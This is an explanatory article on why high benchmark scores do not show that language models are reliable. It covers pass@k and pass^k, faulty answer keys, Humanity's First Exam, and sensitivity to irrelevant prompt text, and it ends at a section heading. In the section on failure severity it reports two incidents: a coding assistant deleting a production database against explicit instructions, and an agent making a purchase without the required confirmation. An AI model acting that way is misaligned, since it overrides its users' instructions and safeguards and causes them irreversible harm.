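# Why high benchmark scores do not show that a language model is reliable on a given task, and how this misleads users

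## What a benchmark score tells a user and what it leaves out

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a request, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers, researchers and government institutes compare them using benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The public usually sees the result as one number, the headline score, which is the model's average success rate over all the tasks. Companies put these scores in almost every announcement of a new model, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out, and they usually pick the tests on which the new model beats its competitors.

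According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), organisations adopting AI use capability evaluations to judge whether a system can automate specific tasks for them. A high average on someone else's test is weaker evidence for that than it looks, even when the test is good.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous such problem (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Yet that autumn, when Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested current models in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), models from several companies could not correctly count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising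 from them.

### How answers become a score

A benchmark can include nearly any task with an answer that someone can mark. GSM-8K, a well-known example, has more than eight thousand elementary school math word problems. FrontierMath has hundreds of math problems, from undergraduate to research level.

Marking is easiest when the model picks from given options or the question has one set answer, because a simple program can compare the reply with the key. Open-ended tasks need a rubric, which sets explicit criteria for each level. A person can apply the rubric, but often a language model does, as an "LLM judge". In Humanity's First Exam, the judge receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and returns only yes or no. Its instructions are to accept "ten" for "10" and 180 minutes for three hours. LLM judges also make mistakes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,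 Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, published guidance called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators to compare a sample of the judge's marks with human ones. It also warns that automatic marking leads evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score, which may not be what they set out to measure.

A model's repeated attempts at the same task, called runs, can come out differently because the model normally picks each next word with some randomness. Setting that randomness to zero does not fully remove the variation, because rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the servers still affect the output. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents (models that use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal) five times on every task,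 with the randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it. The agents still often failed on one run at tasks they had solved on another.

If a model gets *c* of *n* runs right on some task, its success rate on that task is *p* = *c*/*n*. The headline score is the mean of these rates over all *T* tasks:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

Benchmarks for agents typically run each task once, so every *p* is either 0 or 1 and the score is the fraction of tasks solved. Evaluators can also run each task several times and count it as solved if any run succeeds, or if most do, which gives the same model a different score. The US standards institute NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

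The headline score is useful for ranking models, and it gives an estimate of how often a model succeeds on questions like those in the test. A plain average doesn't show how hard each question was or how much each source contributed to the variation in results. NIST fitted a statistical model to estimate both when it analysed 22 leading models on three popular benchmarks. The score can also mislead if the model saw the questions, or near copies of them, during training. According to the Yale Review essay, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, its training cut-off, and much worse on later ones. Nor does the score show whether results from test conditions carry over to real use, which evaluators call external validity.

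Even if a benchmark has fresh questions, correct marking, realistic conditions and plenty of runs, the average score still leaves out something that a user needs.

### Two models that both score 90%

Two models can each score 90% on the same 100 tasks but fail in different ways. A patchy model always solves the same 90 tasks and fails the other ten. An erratic model fails each task at random, one time in ten. In the formula above, the patchy model has 90 success rates of 1 and ten of 0, the erratic model has 100 success rates of 0.9, and both average 0.9.

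Someone who has to do these hundred tasks every week can work well with the patchy model. One trial shows which ten it fails; suppose they all involve reading handwriting. The user can give those ten to a colleague and the other ninety to the model, which gets them all right every week.

The same plan does not work with the erratic model. A trial again turns up about ten failures, and the colleague can take those ten tasks. But the model still fails one in ten of the remaining ninety, so it gives about nine wrong answers every week, on different tasks each time. The chance that all ninety are right is 0.9 to the power of 90, or about one in 13,000. Somebody has to check all ninety answers to find the errors, and for many tasks checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

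Both models get about 90 answers right on a single run of the benchmark, so a second run is needed to tell them apart. The patchy model fails the same ten tasks again, while the erratic model's two lists of failures have, on average, one task in common.

Rabanser and colleagues make the same argument about agents. An agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, they say, can have the same accuracy as one that fails unpredictably, but people can divide the work between themselves and the agent only in the first case. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on their research, therefore asks evaluators to publish how much the result on each task varies from run to run.

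On tasks outside the original hundred, the patchy model is easier to use safely only if its failures are identifiable. If its ten failures have nothing visible in common, a user cannot tell whether a new task belongs with them, and the patchy model is then about as hard to use safely as the erratic one.

The erratic model even has one advantage. Because its errors fall at random, a user can run each task three times and take the majority answer, which will be right at least 97.2% of the time, while no amount of repetition rescues the patchy model's ten. (This triples the cost, and it only makes sense where the user can compare the answers and a wrong attempt does no damage.)

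Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, roughly half of the shortfall on their strictest measure came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it failed on only some of them.

### Capability, reliability and the cost of a failure

Everyday talk about what a model "can do" mixes up capability and reliability. Capability is what a model can do on at least some attempts. Reliability is how dependably it does a task across runs, wordings and conditions. The erratic model is capable of all hundred tasks but not fully reliable on any of them. The patchy model is incapable of ten tasks and perfectly reliable on the other ninety, at least from run to run.

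Engineers have long used "reliability" in much this sense. Princeton University's comment uses a definition from international standards: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. By this definition, an agent that succeeds on 70% of its attempts at a task is not reliable at that task, even though it would probably succeed in a demonstration.

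Whether a user needs capability or reliability depends on what happens to the output. Capability was enough for the Riemann proof, which was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had run the proof through several independent checkers and certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It didn't matter how many earlier attempts had failed, because the checkers would have rejected a faulty proof. A company that lets a model answer its customers usually has no such checker, so every wrong answer reaches a customer.

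The distinction between accuracy and consistency matters less as models approach perfect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is right 100% of the time is also perfectly consistent. They add that current models are far from this limit on realistic tasks for agents, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models reach high scores on the old ones. On easier tasks, the distinction may matter less to users. At 99% accuracy, an erratic model gets about one task in a hundred wrong, instead of ten at 90%, and many users could accept that.

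A headline benchmark score does not measure how much harm each error causes. A reply in the wrong format and a deleted file lower the score by the same amount. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database against explicit instructions. Earlier that year, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it made a $31.43 purchase without the confirmation that OpenAI's own safeguards required. Rabanser and colleagues, who discuss both incidents, calculate risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does. They leave this figure out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look good in an average.

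The severity of errors therefore needs its own column, next to capability and reliability. A database agent that deletes a table once in ten thousand queries may be unusable, even though it scores far better than one that returns results in the wrong order for one query in ten, which is only a nuisance.

### From a high score to an unchecked task

A user who sees a high score and decides to leave a task to the model has made several inferences at once, mostly without noticing. Written out, they go like this:

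1. The model scores highly on a benchmark.
2. So it will do this task.
3. It will do it every time, whatever words the request comes in.
4. It will hold up over a long job.
5. It will do other tasks of similar difficulty.
6. So nobody needs to check its output.

Most of this is fair for a human candidate. An accountant who passes a demanding exam can almost certainly add up a column of figures, on any day and however the request is worded. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills. The Yale Review essay argues that this does not hold for AI, whose unevenness across kinds of tasks is called jaggedness. It adds that exams written for humans rest on assumptions about the candidate, such as that nobody has memorised large portions of the internet.

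Each step after the score can be wrong even when the others are right. The patchy model's good average doesn't show that it can do a particular task, because it will fail on any of its ten bad ones. The erratic model doesn't succeed every time. A chatbot that the New York City government launched for businesses in 2024 was also erratic. Rabanser and colleagues recount that it gave differing wrong answers to ten journalists who had asked it the same question.

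The third step covers both repetition and wording, but they are separate matters. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that handles "I want to cancel my subscription" but fails on "please end my plan". Such an agent could be consistent from run to run, always right with the first phrase and always wrong with the second, and it would get a perfect score on a benchmark that used only the first.

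A model that does every short task well, however it is worded, may still fail a long one, because an early mistake can spoil every later step that depends on it. A model that completes long tasks in one field may also fail a task in another field that looks no harder to a person.

The last step, concluding that a model that performs well needs no checking, can fail even where the earlier steps hold up fairly well, because it depends on how much harm the remaining errors would do and whether anyone would catch them. When a person reviews and edits each output before it takes effect, an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying. Rabanser and colleagues credit this arrangement with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. Without a reviewer, the model's output takes effect directly. They judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably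 on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

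## Solving a task once and solving it every time

Researchers can compute separate scores for capability and reliability, along with the ordinary success rate, from the same set of runs.

### Three scores from one set of runs

Most headline scores average pass@1, the probability that a single run is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs is correct, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* runs are correct. When *k* is 1, all three are equal. As *k* grows, pass@k rises towards 100% for any task the model can solve at all, while pass^k falls towards zero for any task it sometimes fails.

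Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on every run, independently of its other runs. Then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Evaluators don't know *p*, though. They have *n* runs, of which *c* are correct. So they work out what would happen if someone drew *k* of those *n* runs at random, without putting any back:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*.

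The same runs can give very different scores, depending on the metric. If a model gets five of six runs right, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to draw four of the six runs. Every draw contains a success, because only one run failed, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the draws avoid the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
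| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It may seem simpler to put the observed rate of 5/6 straight into p^k, which gives 48% instead of 33%. That shortcut is biased. Imagine a model that solves a task half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 25%, and test it with two runs. A quarter of the time it gets both right, half the time it gets one right, and a quarter of the time it gets neither. Squaring the observed rate gives 100%, 25% and 0% in these cases, which averages out at 37.5%. Drawing without replacement gives 100%, 0% and 0%, which averages out at the correct 25%. For pass@k the shortcut errs in the other direction: *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that it consistently underestimates. (An unbiased estimate from six runs is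 still a rough one for any single task. It becomes useful when evaluators average it over hundreds of tasks.)

Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run tests on each attempt and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in jobs such as customer service, introduced pass^k for tasks that an agent must get right every time.

Pass@4 and pass^4 distinguish the two imaginary models from the previous section, which both scored 90%. The patchy model always solves the same 90 tasks, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. The erratic model fails any task one time in ten, so its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is 66%. The gap between pass@k and pass^k shows how much of a model's failure is intermittent.

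Real models differ in the same way. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) has results for eleven models with eight runs per task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both pass 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 passes 16% of the tasks on all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passes practically none. GPT-6 Astra passes 44% of single runs but only 13% of the tasks on all eight, fewer than GLM-5.2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 69% of single runs, and it passes 44% of the tasks on all eight runs and 87% on at least one.

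### Wrong answer keys used to hide real failures

Pass^k needs an accurate answer key. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, even a perfect model cannot score above 95%, and nobody can tell a good model's last few failures from mistakes in the key.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual life of a benchmark. Models start below 50%, climb to around 90 or 95%, and stop improving. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated, blame the remaining errors on bad labels, and switch to a harder one. This has left developers with little reason to fix the last 5%.

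The MIT team checked whether the remaining errors came from mistakes in the answer key. They took samples from fifteen older benchmarks, gave each question to several models, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as a GSM8K problem with ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. They called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, since a score of 100% was now possible.

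As suspected, bad labels explained some of the models' apparent errors. On SVAMP, a set of elementary math problems, 77% of them came from faulty questions or answers. On GSM8K it was 48%, so about half of the errors were real. On a test of what a pronoun refers to, 90% were real. One question described someone who stirs coffee with a pen because there is no spoon, and finds that "it" got full of ink. Most of the models tested couldn't correctly say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

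Some of the real failures followed patterns that an average score would not show. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85% of the time. When asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. It made this mistake on about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

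Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the error counts are weak evidence about current ones. The assumption that the remaining errors were label noise was still false for several benchmarks, and that finding remains useful. Vendrow and colleagues also scored each model only once per question, so their results cannot distinguish questions a model always fails from those it sometimes fails.

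### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam combines easy, audited questions with repeated runs. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced it on 24 November, along with a hackathon on Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions.

Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit of elementary mistakes by newly released models. They worked out a list of 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, and wrote new questions, called seeds, for each. A seed had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge to answer, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four runs.

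Each seed then got four variants, with, for example, new names, reordered clauses or a different picture. The variants test the same skill at the same difficulty, but the answer can change. In one seed, the model has to name the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. In a variant, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. At least one model also had to get each variant wrong, this time from a panel of seven.

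Four people independently tried to solve each seed with pen and paper, without calculators or search. The team started with 315 families, each made up of a seed and its variants, and dropped 64 because fewer than three of the four people got the seed right. They dropped another 115 after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and variants that changed the task. They then removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts each. Of these 544 prompts, 316 include a picture.

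The team ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools. Their strictest score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model solves all four prompts in a family on four runs each, or 16 runs in total. They calculate it by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 values. A model that always solves three of the prompts but solves the fourth on only five of six runs therefore scores 33% for that family.

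The top five models get 96 to 98% of single runs right, but on average only 85.8% when all 16 runs must succeed. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reaches 92.4%. A selection of the results looks like this:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | All 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
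| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and more than 29 points behind on the strictest score. (With only 136 families, the scores near the top carry a margin of error of about four to six points, so the exact order there means little.)

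Kelly and colleagues emphasise the difference between the strictest score and the most lenient one, which requires just one correct run out of the 16. This "Family Reliability Gap" ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability. The lenient score is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model can pass by solving one of the four prompts and failing the other three every time. Pass@4 on individual prompts is a fairer measure of what a model can do, and no model scores above 98.4% on it.

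### Steady failures and intermittent ones

Averaged over the 18 models, failures split roughly evenly between steady ones, where all six runs are wrong, and run-to-run variation, but the table shows that the balance differs a lot between models. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the exam, all four runs on a prompt fail 2.1% of the time, and at least one of the four fails 2.5% of the time. So when it fails a prompt, it nearly always keeps failing it, much like the patchy model in the earlier example. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, the figures are 16% and 47%, so most of its failures are intermittent.

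A model that fails some tasks is easier to use if users can recognise those tasks, but that looks hard on this exam. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure have exactly one prompt that the model fails, and it solves the other three on all six runs. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 wrong runs out of 108, while the other three prompts had 11 wrong runs in total. Someone who tried a model on those three first would reasonably have concluded that it could do this kind of task.

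About 73% of the wrong answers come from misreading a picture. The most common mistakes are misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A user skimming the reply could easily miss such an error. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different.

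These shares are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned the causes, and people only spot-checked them. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases. More than half of the exam's prompts include pictures. The top nine models pass all 16 runs on 83 to 97% of text-only families, compared with 64 to 89% of families with pictures, so someone who uses a model only for text can expect a lower failure rate than the exam's overall rate.

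Most current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate to work through a problem before answering. Raising it mainly makes the models more consistent. The lenient score stays close to 100% at both low and high effort, while the strictest score rises from 63% to 81% for Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even a little effort can help a lot. Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 8% with no reasoning effort, 37% at the low setting and 45% at the high one.

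The gain from extra effort depends heavily on the kind of task. High effort raises Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on math and rule-following prompts, but only from 67% to 70% on vision prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, extra effort adds about 30 points on logical deduction and about two on counting objects. Gemini 4 Neon, however, scores about the same at either setting. A user who gets an unreliable answer can therefore try a higher setting if the model slipped in working through steps, but this probably won't help much if the model misread an image.

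### People and models fail at different things

Across 19 of the narrow skills, human and model accuracy have a rank correlation of −0.64, meaning that skills that are harder for people tend to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

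The correlation rests on fairly thin data. The human figures come from all 315 candidate seeds but the model figures come only from the 136 that were kept, and some skills, including logical deduction, ended up with only two families. People also had to do arithmetic without a calculator. Still, the five models that helped to select the questions show the same pattern across the broad categories on all 315 seeds, doing best at math and worst at vision. Asking whether a person would find a task easy is therefore a natural but poor way for users to guess whether a model will get it right, at least among tasks like these.

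### How much of the gap comes from the design

Kelly and colleagues kept prompts only if some model failed them, so the exam is not a sample of everyday requests. A 2% error rate on it doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2% of simple questions wrong in ordinary use, where the true rate is presumably lower. The team points out that 16 of the 18 models came out after prompt collection had ended, so those models were not used to select the prompts. But answers from models on the exam did influence the later audit and the choice of which variant to drop from each family. Where the audit had flagged no variant, the team dropped a redundant one with the highest pass rate, which left the harder ones in. Newer models may also share some of the weaknesses that made the prompts hard for earlier models.

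A single human rater was right 90.8% of the time on the final seeds, and 12 of the 18 models beat that figure on single runs. The figure overstates human accuracy, because the team had already removed every seed that fewer than three of four people solved. The reviewers attributed all the remaining human errors to slips by the raters.

The team didn't test whether a person could succeed 16 times. If a person's errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would give a perfect set of 16 about 21% of the time, far below the best models' scores. Real people would get bored, or would learn the trick after the second try, and the team didn't test either possibility. Even so, the calculation shows why the 92.4% shouldn't be read as falling short of a human 100%. The exam can support comparisons between models, and between one try and many.

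As a check, the team recomputed the results on the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved. The gap hardly changed, ranging from 7.0 to 80.6 points, so the models' failures don't come mainly from questions that some people also found tricky.

Requiring 16 successes also magnifies small error rates. A model that fails 1% of the time at random gets through all 16 runs 85% of the time, which is about the average for the top five models. The actual models do better than random failure would predict. With a single-run accuracy of 97.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra would get through only 70% of families if its failures were random, but it gets through 92.4% because they are concentrated on a few prompts. Even so, small error rates can have a large effect. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of runs, which alone lowered its strictest score by 4.4 points.

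This magnification is appropriate when it matches the use. A business that sends similar pictures through a model all day, with no one looking at the results, needs something like the 16-run figure. For someone who asks one question once, the relevant figure is pass@1, where the best model is wrong about one time in 45, even on prompts the team selected to be difficult for models.

Faulty answer keys could matter here too, for the same reason as in the platinum benchmarks. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly right. That is a small share, but if the disputed answers are concentrated on a few prompts, they would affect the best models most, because those models have few other failures.

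### How quickly the gap is closing

In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues used GPT-5.5, among other models, to select their seeds. GPT-5.5 has a Family Reliability Gap of 48 points. By November, the gap was down to under eight points with GPT-6.2 Astra. This drop somewhat exaggerates the progress, since the team kept prompts partly because GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries failed them.

Models that were not on the selection panel give a cleaner comparison. The gap fell from 44 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13 for GPT-6.2 Sol, and from 50 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus improved more slowly, from 52 points in version 5 to 36 in version 5.5. OpenAI's small model Luna didn't improve, with a gap of 70 points in the 5.6 generation and 73 in GPT-6. Large models are quickly becoming more consistent on these tasks, but users of cheap, fast models may see little of that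 improvement.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares Luna with Sol, a stronger model from the same family, at finding the root cause of faults, with three runs per case. The share of cases solved at least once is only two to seven percentage points higher with Sol, but Sol is far more consistent. The share solved on some runs and not others drops from about a third with Luna to 7 or 8% with Sol. With Luna, the same agent scored from 62% to 76% depending on the run, so a published score from one run of a weak model can be off by more than the difference between rival products.

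*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests 19 models on 467 tasks that involve chains of calls to other software. When a model needs to succeed in only one of five runs, all 19 score between 85% and 92%. When it must succeed in all five, scores range from 42% to 86%. The leading models' all-five scores are only two to four points below their averages, while GPT-5.4-mini's is 26 points below. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, gave GPT-6 Astra ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. On the tasks graded pass or fail, its curves for pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k) stay nearly flat and close together. For two weaker models, pass@k climbs almost to GPT-6 Astra's level as k increases, while pass^k falls.

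However, consistency on one benchmark doesn't carry over to the next. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 44% to 13% over eight runs of FinancialAuditBench. On the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), each run 20 times, Claude Opus 5 has the highest rate of success in all 20 runs, at 47.5%. Kimi K3 solves 94% of these tasks at least once but under 18% in all 20 runs. The all-20 figures come from the shortcut formula, which tends to overestimate, so the true figures are probably lower. The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time has narrowed a great deal on easy questions but remains wide on much of the work that companies would like to automate.

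### If a perfect judge picked the best answer

If models often succeed on one run and fail on another, a single-run score could also be said to understate what they can do, since somebody could run them several times and keep the good answers. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with 21 models and 16 benchmarks, using ten runs of each model on each question. All eleven authors work at Martian, which develops software for routing requests between models; one is also at the University of Oxford and another at ThoughtWorks. Martian stands to gain if customers believe that combining models works much better than picking one.

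They first imagine a router that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. On average, this router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark. Choosing the highest of 21 noisy averages tends to pick models that got lucky, so they estimated that bias and removed it from the figure.

Next they let every model answer every question ten times, and assume a judge that always picks a correct answer if any attempt produced one. This cuts errors by 82% and raises average accuracy from 82.4% to 95.2%. This setup is pass@k for a whole pool of models, with up to 210 attempts at each question.

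The 82% depends on the judge making no mistakes and costing nothing, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. By their figures, the simplest version of the scheme costs about 55 times as much as the best single model, even excluding the cost of the judge, though they believe smarter methods would reduce this. A perfect judge also gives credit for lucky guesses. GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the scheme reaches 100%, normally offers four options per question, so 21 random guesses would include a correct answer 99.8% of the time.

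A small calculation shows how much hangs on the judge. Suppose a model's answers are right with probability *p*, and the judge accepts every right answer but also lets through a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The user keeps running the model until the judge accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is right is then:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a judge accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, a model that is right half the time ends up right 91% of the time. A model that is right 5% of the time ends up right only 34% of the time, although its pass@k approaches 100% with more attempts. More attempts don't raise that 34%, because each one is also another chance for the judge to accept a wrong answer. An imperfect judge therefore does worst on the tasks where pass@k most exceeds pass@1.

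In some fields, answers can be checked almost perfectly. The Lean checkers that certified the Riemann proof are the clearest example, and good tests for a computer program come fairly close. In these fields, Fowler and colleagues are right that a single-run score is too pessimistic. A shop assistant who asks a model whether a customer qualifies for a refund has no such check, and would not know which of five different answers to give.

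## Answers that change when the question does not

Pass^k describes what happens when a model gets the same prompt several times. But two customers with the same question about a refund will word it differently, and one may paste in a long email thread first. A model is invariant if its answer stays the same under changes like these, which add no relevant information.

A model can be consistent across identical runs without being invariant to phrasing, like the imagined customer service agent that handles only one way of asking to cancel a subscription. The erratic model from the earlier example is invariant but not consistent, because it fails one time in ten however the user phrases the task. A single changed answer is therefore very weak evidence that the phrasing mattered, since the answer might have changed anyway. To test invariance, an evaluator has to run each version of a question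 many times and compare the success rates.

### Nonsense in front of the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, ran such a test with meaningless text. They made up 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters, excluding common English words. From these they built ten passages of about 21,000 characters each, which they placed before questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard expert questions, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers.

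Eight models answered up to 500 questions per benchmark. Each model answered each question 20 times on its own and 20 times with nonsense in front, twice for each passage. The change on question *i* is:

Δᵢ = (success rate with the added text) − (success rate without it)

Zhang and colleagues summarise the changes over all *N* questions in three ways:

average change = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

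worst-tail degradation = −(mean of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions where it is lowest)

Suppose a test has two questions. Without the nonsense, a model gets the first right on 25% of runs and the second on 75%. With it, the first rises to 75% and the second falls to 25%. The changes are +0.5 and −0.5, so the average change is zero and the headline score stays at 50%. Instability, which ignores the signs, is 0.5. Worst-tail degradation is also 0.5, because a tenth of two questions rounds up to one, and the worst one is the second question.

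In the real test, headline scores hardly moved for the best models. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. The other two measures were often much larger. This selection, in percentage points, includes the highest value of each:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
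|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro is the cleanest case. It lost nearly 20 points on its worst tenth of questions, and the average didn't move because it gained about as much on others. The record instability of 13.6 is a less convincing example of a hidden problem, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy also rose by 8.5 points, which anyone comparing headline scores would notice. (Why meaningless text should make a model better at science questions is unclear.)

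The 53.2-point drop describes only the 19 GPQA questions where Mistral Large 3's score fell most, so it is not the chance that irrelevant text will spoil an answer. A drop of that size on a tenth of the questions lowers the overall score by about five points, and gains on other questions offset part of that loss. Scores on most questions barely changed. The tenth that improved most and the tenth that worsened most account for 88% of all the change.

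### How much of it is luck

Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the true rate on a question is 50%, with or without the nonsense, the rates measured in two sets of 20 runs will still differ by 12.5 points on average. Instability counts every such difference as positive, so chance alone raises it. Chance affects worst-tail degradation even more, because that measure selects the questions with the unluckiest results.

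Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from the runs without nonsense. They drew runs at random from that pool, treated some as the baseline and the rest as if they had nonsense in front, and calculated both measures. Nothing differed between the two groups, so any degradation they found was noise. They averaged the results of 1,000 of these fake experiments and subtracted that average to get the figures in the table. The correction was large, cutting GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 20.6 points to 10.0, and Mistral Large 3's on GPQA from 65.3 to 53.2.

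Because they chose the worst questions after seeing the results, some questions could have landed in the worst tenth through bad luck. To check for this, they split the runs in half, chose the worst tenth using one half and measured the drop on the other, where unlucky questions should recover. The drop persisted, and in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark it was larger than the noise-corrected figure, so the main figures are, if anything, slightly low. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the drop was 12.0 instead of 10.0. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, it was 61.7 instead of 53.2, though with a wide margin, from 40 to 75.

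The reasoning settings are a bigger problem. In the main runs, the models used no reasoning, or the least they allowed, which few people would choose for hard science questions. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort, both measures fell sharply, almost to GPT-5.5's level. Raising effort from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation slips largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

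GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning setting, improved when the prompt asked it to work step by step. Its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, presumably because working through steps does little to retrieve a fact. The study also predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far more consistent than GPT-5.5 on Humanity's First Exam. The worst figures are therefore probably too high for today's best models at normal settings, though some questions were still badly affected at every setting tested.

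### Fragile questions are hard to spot

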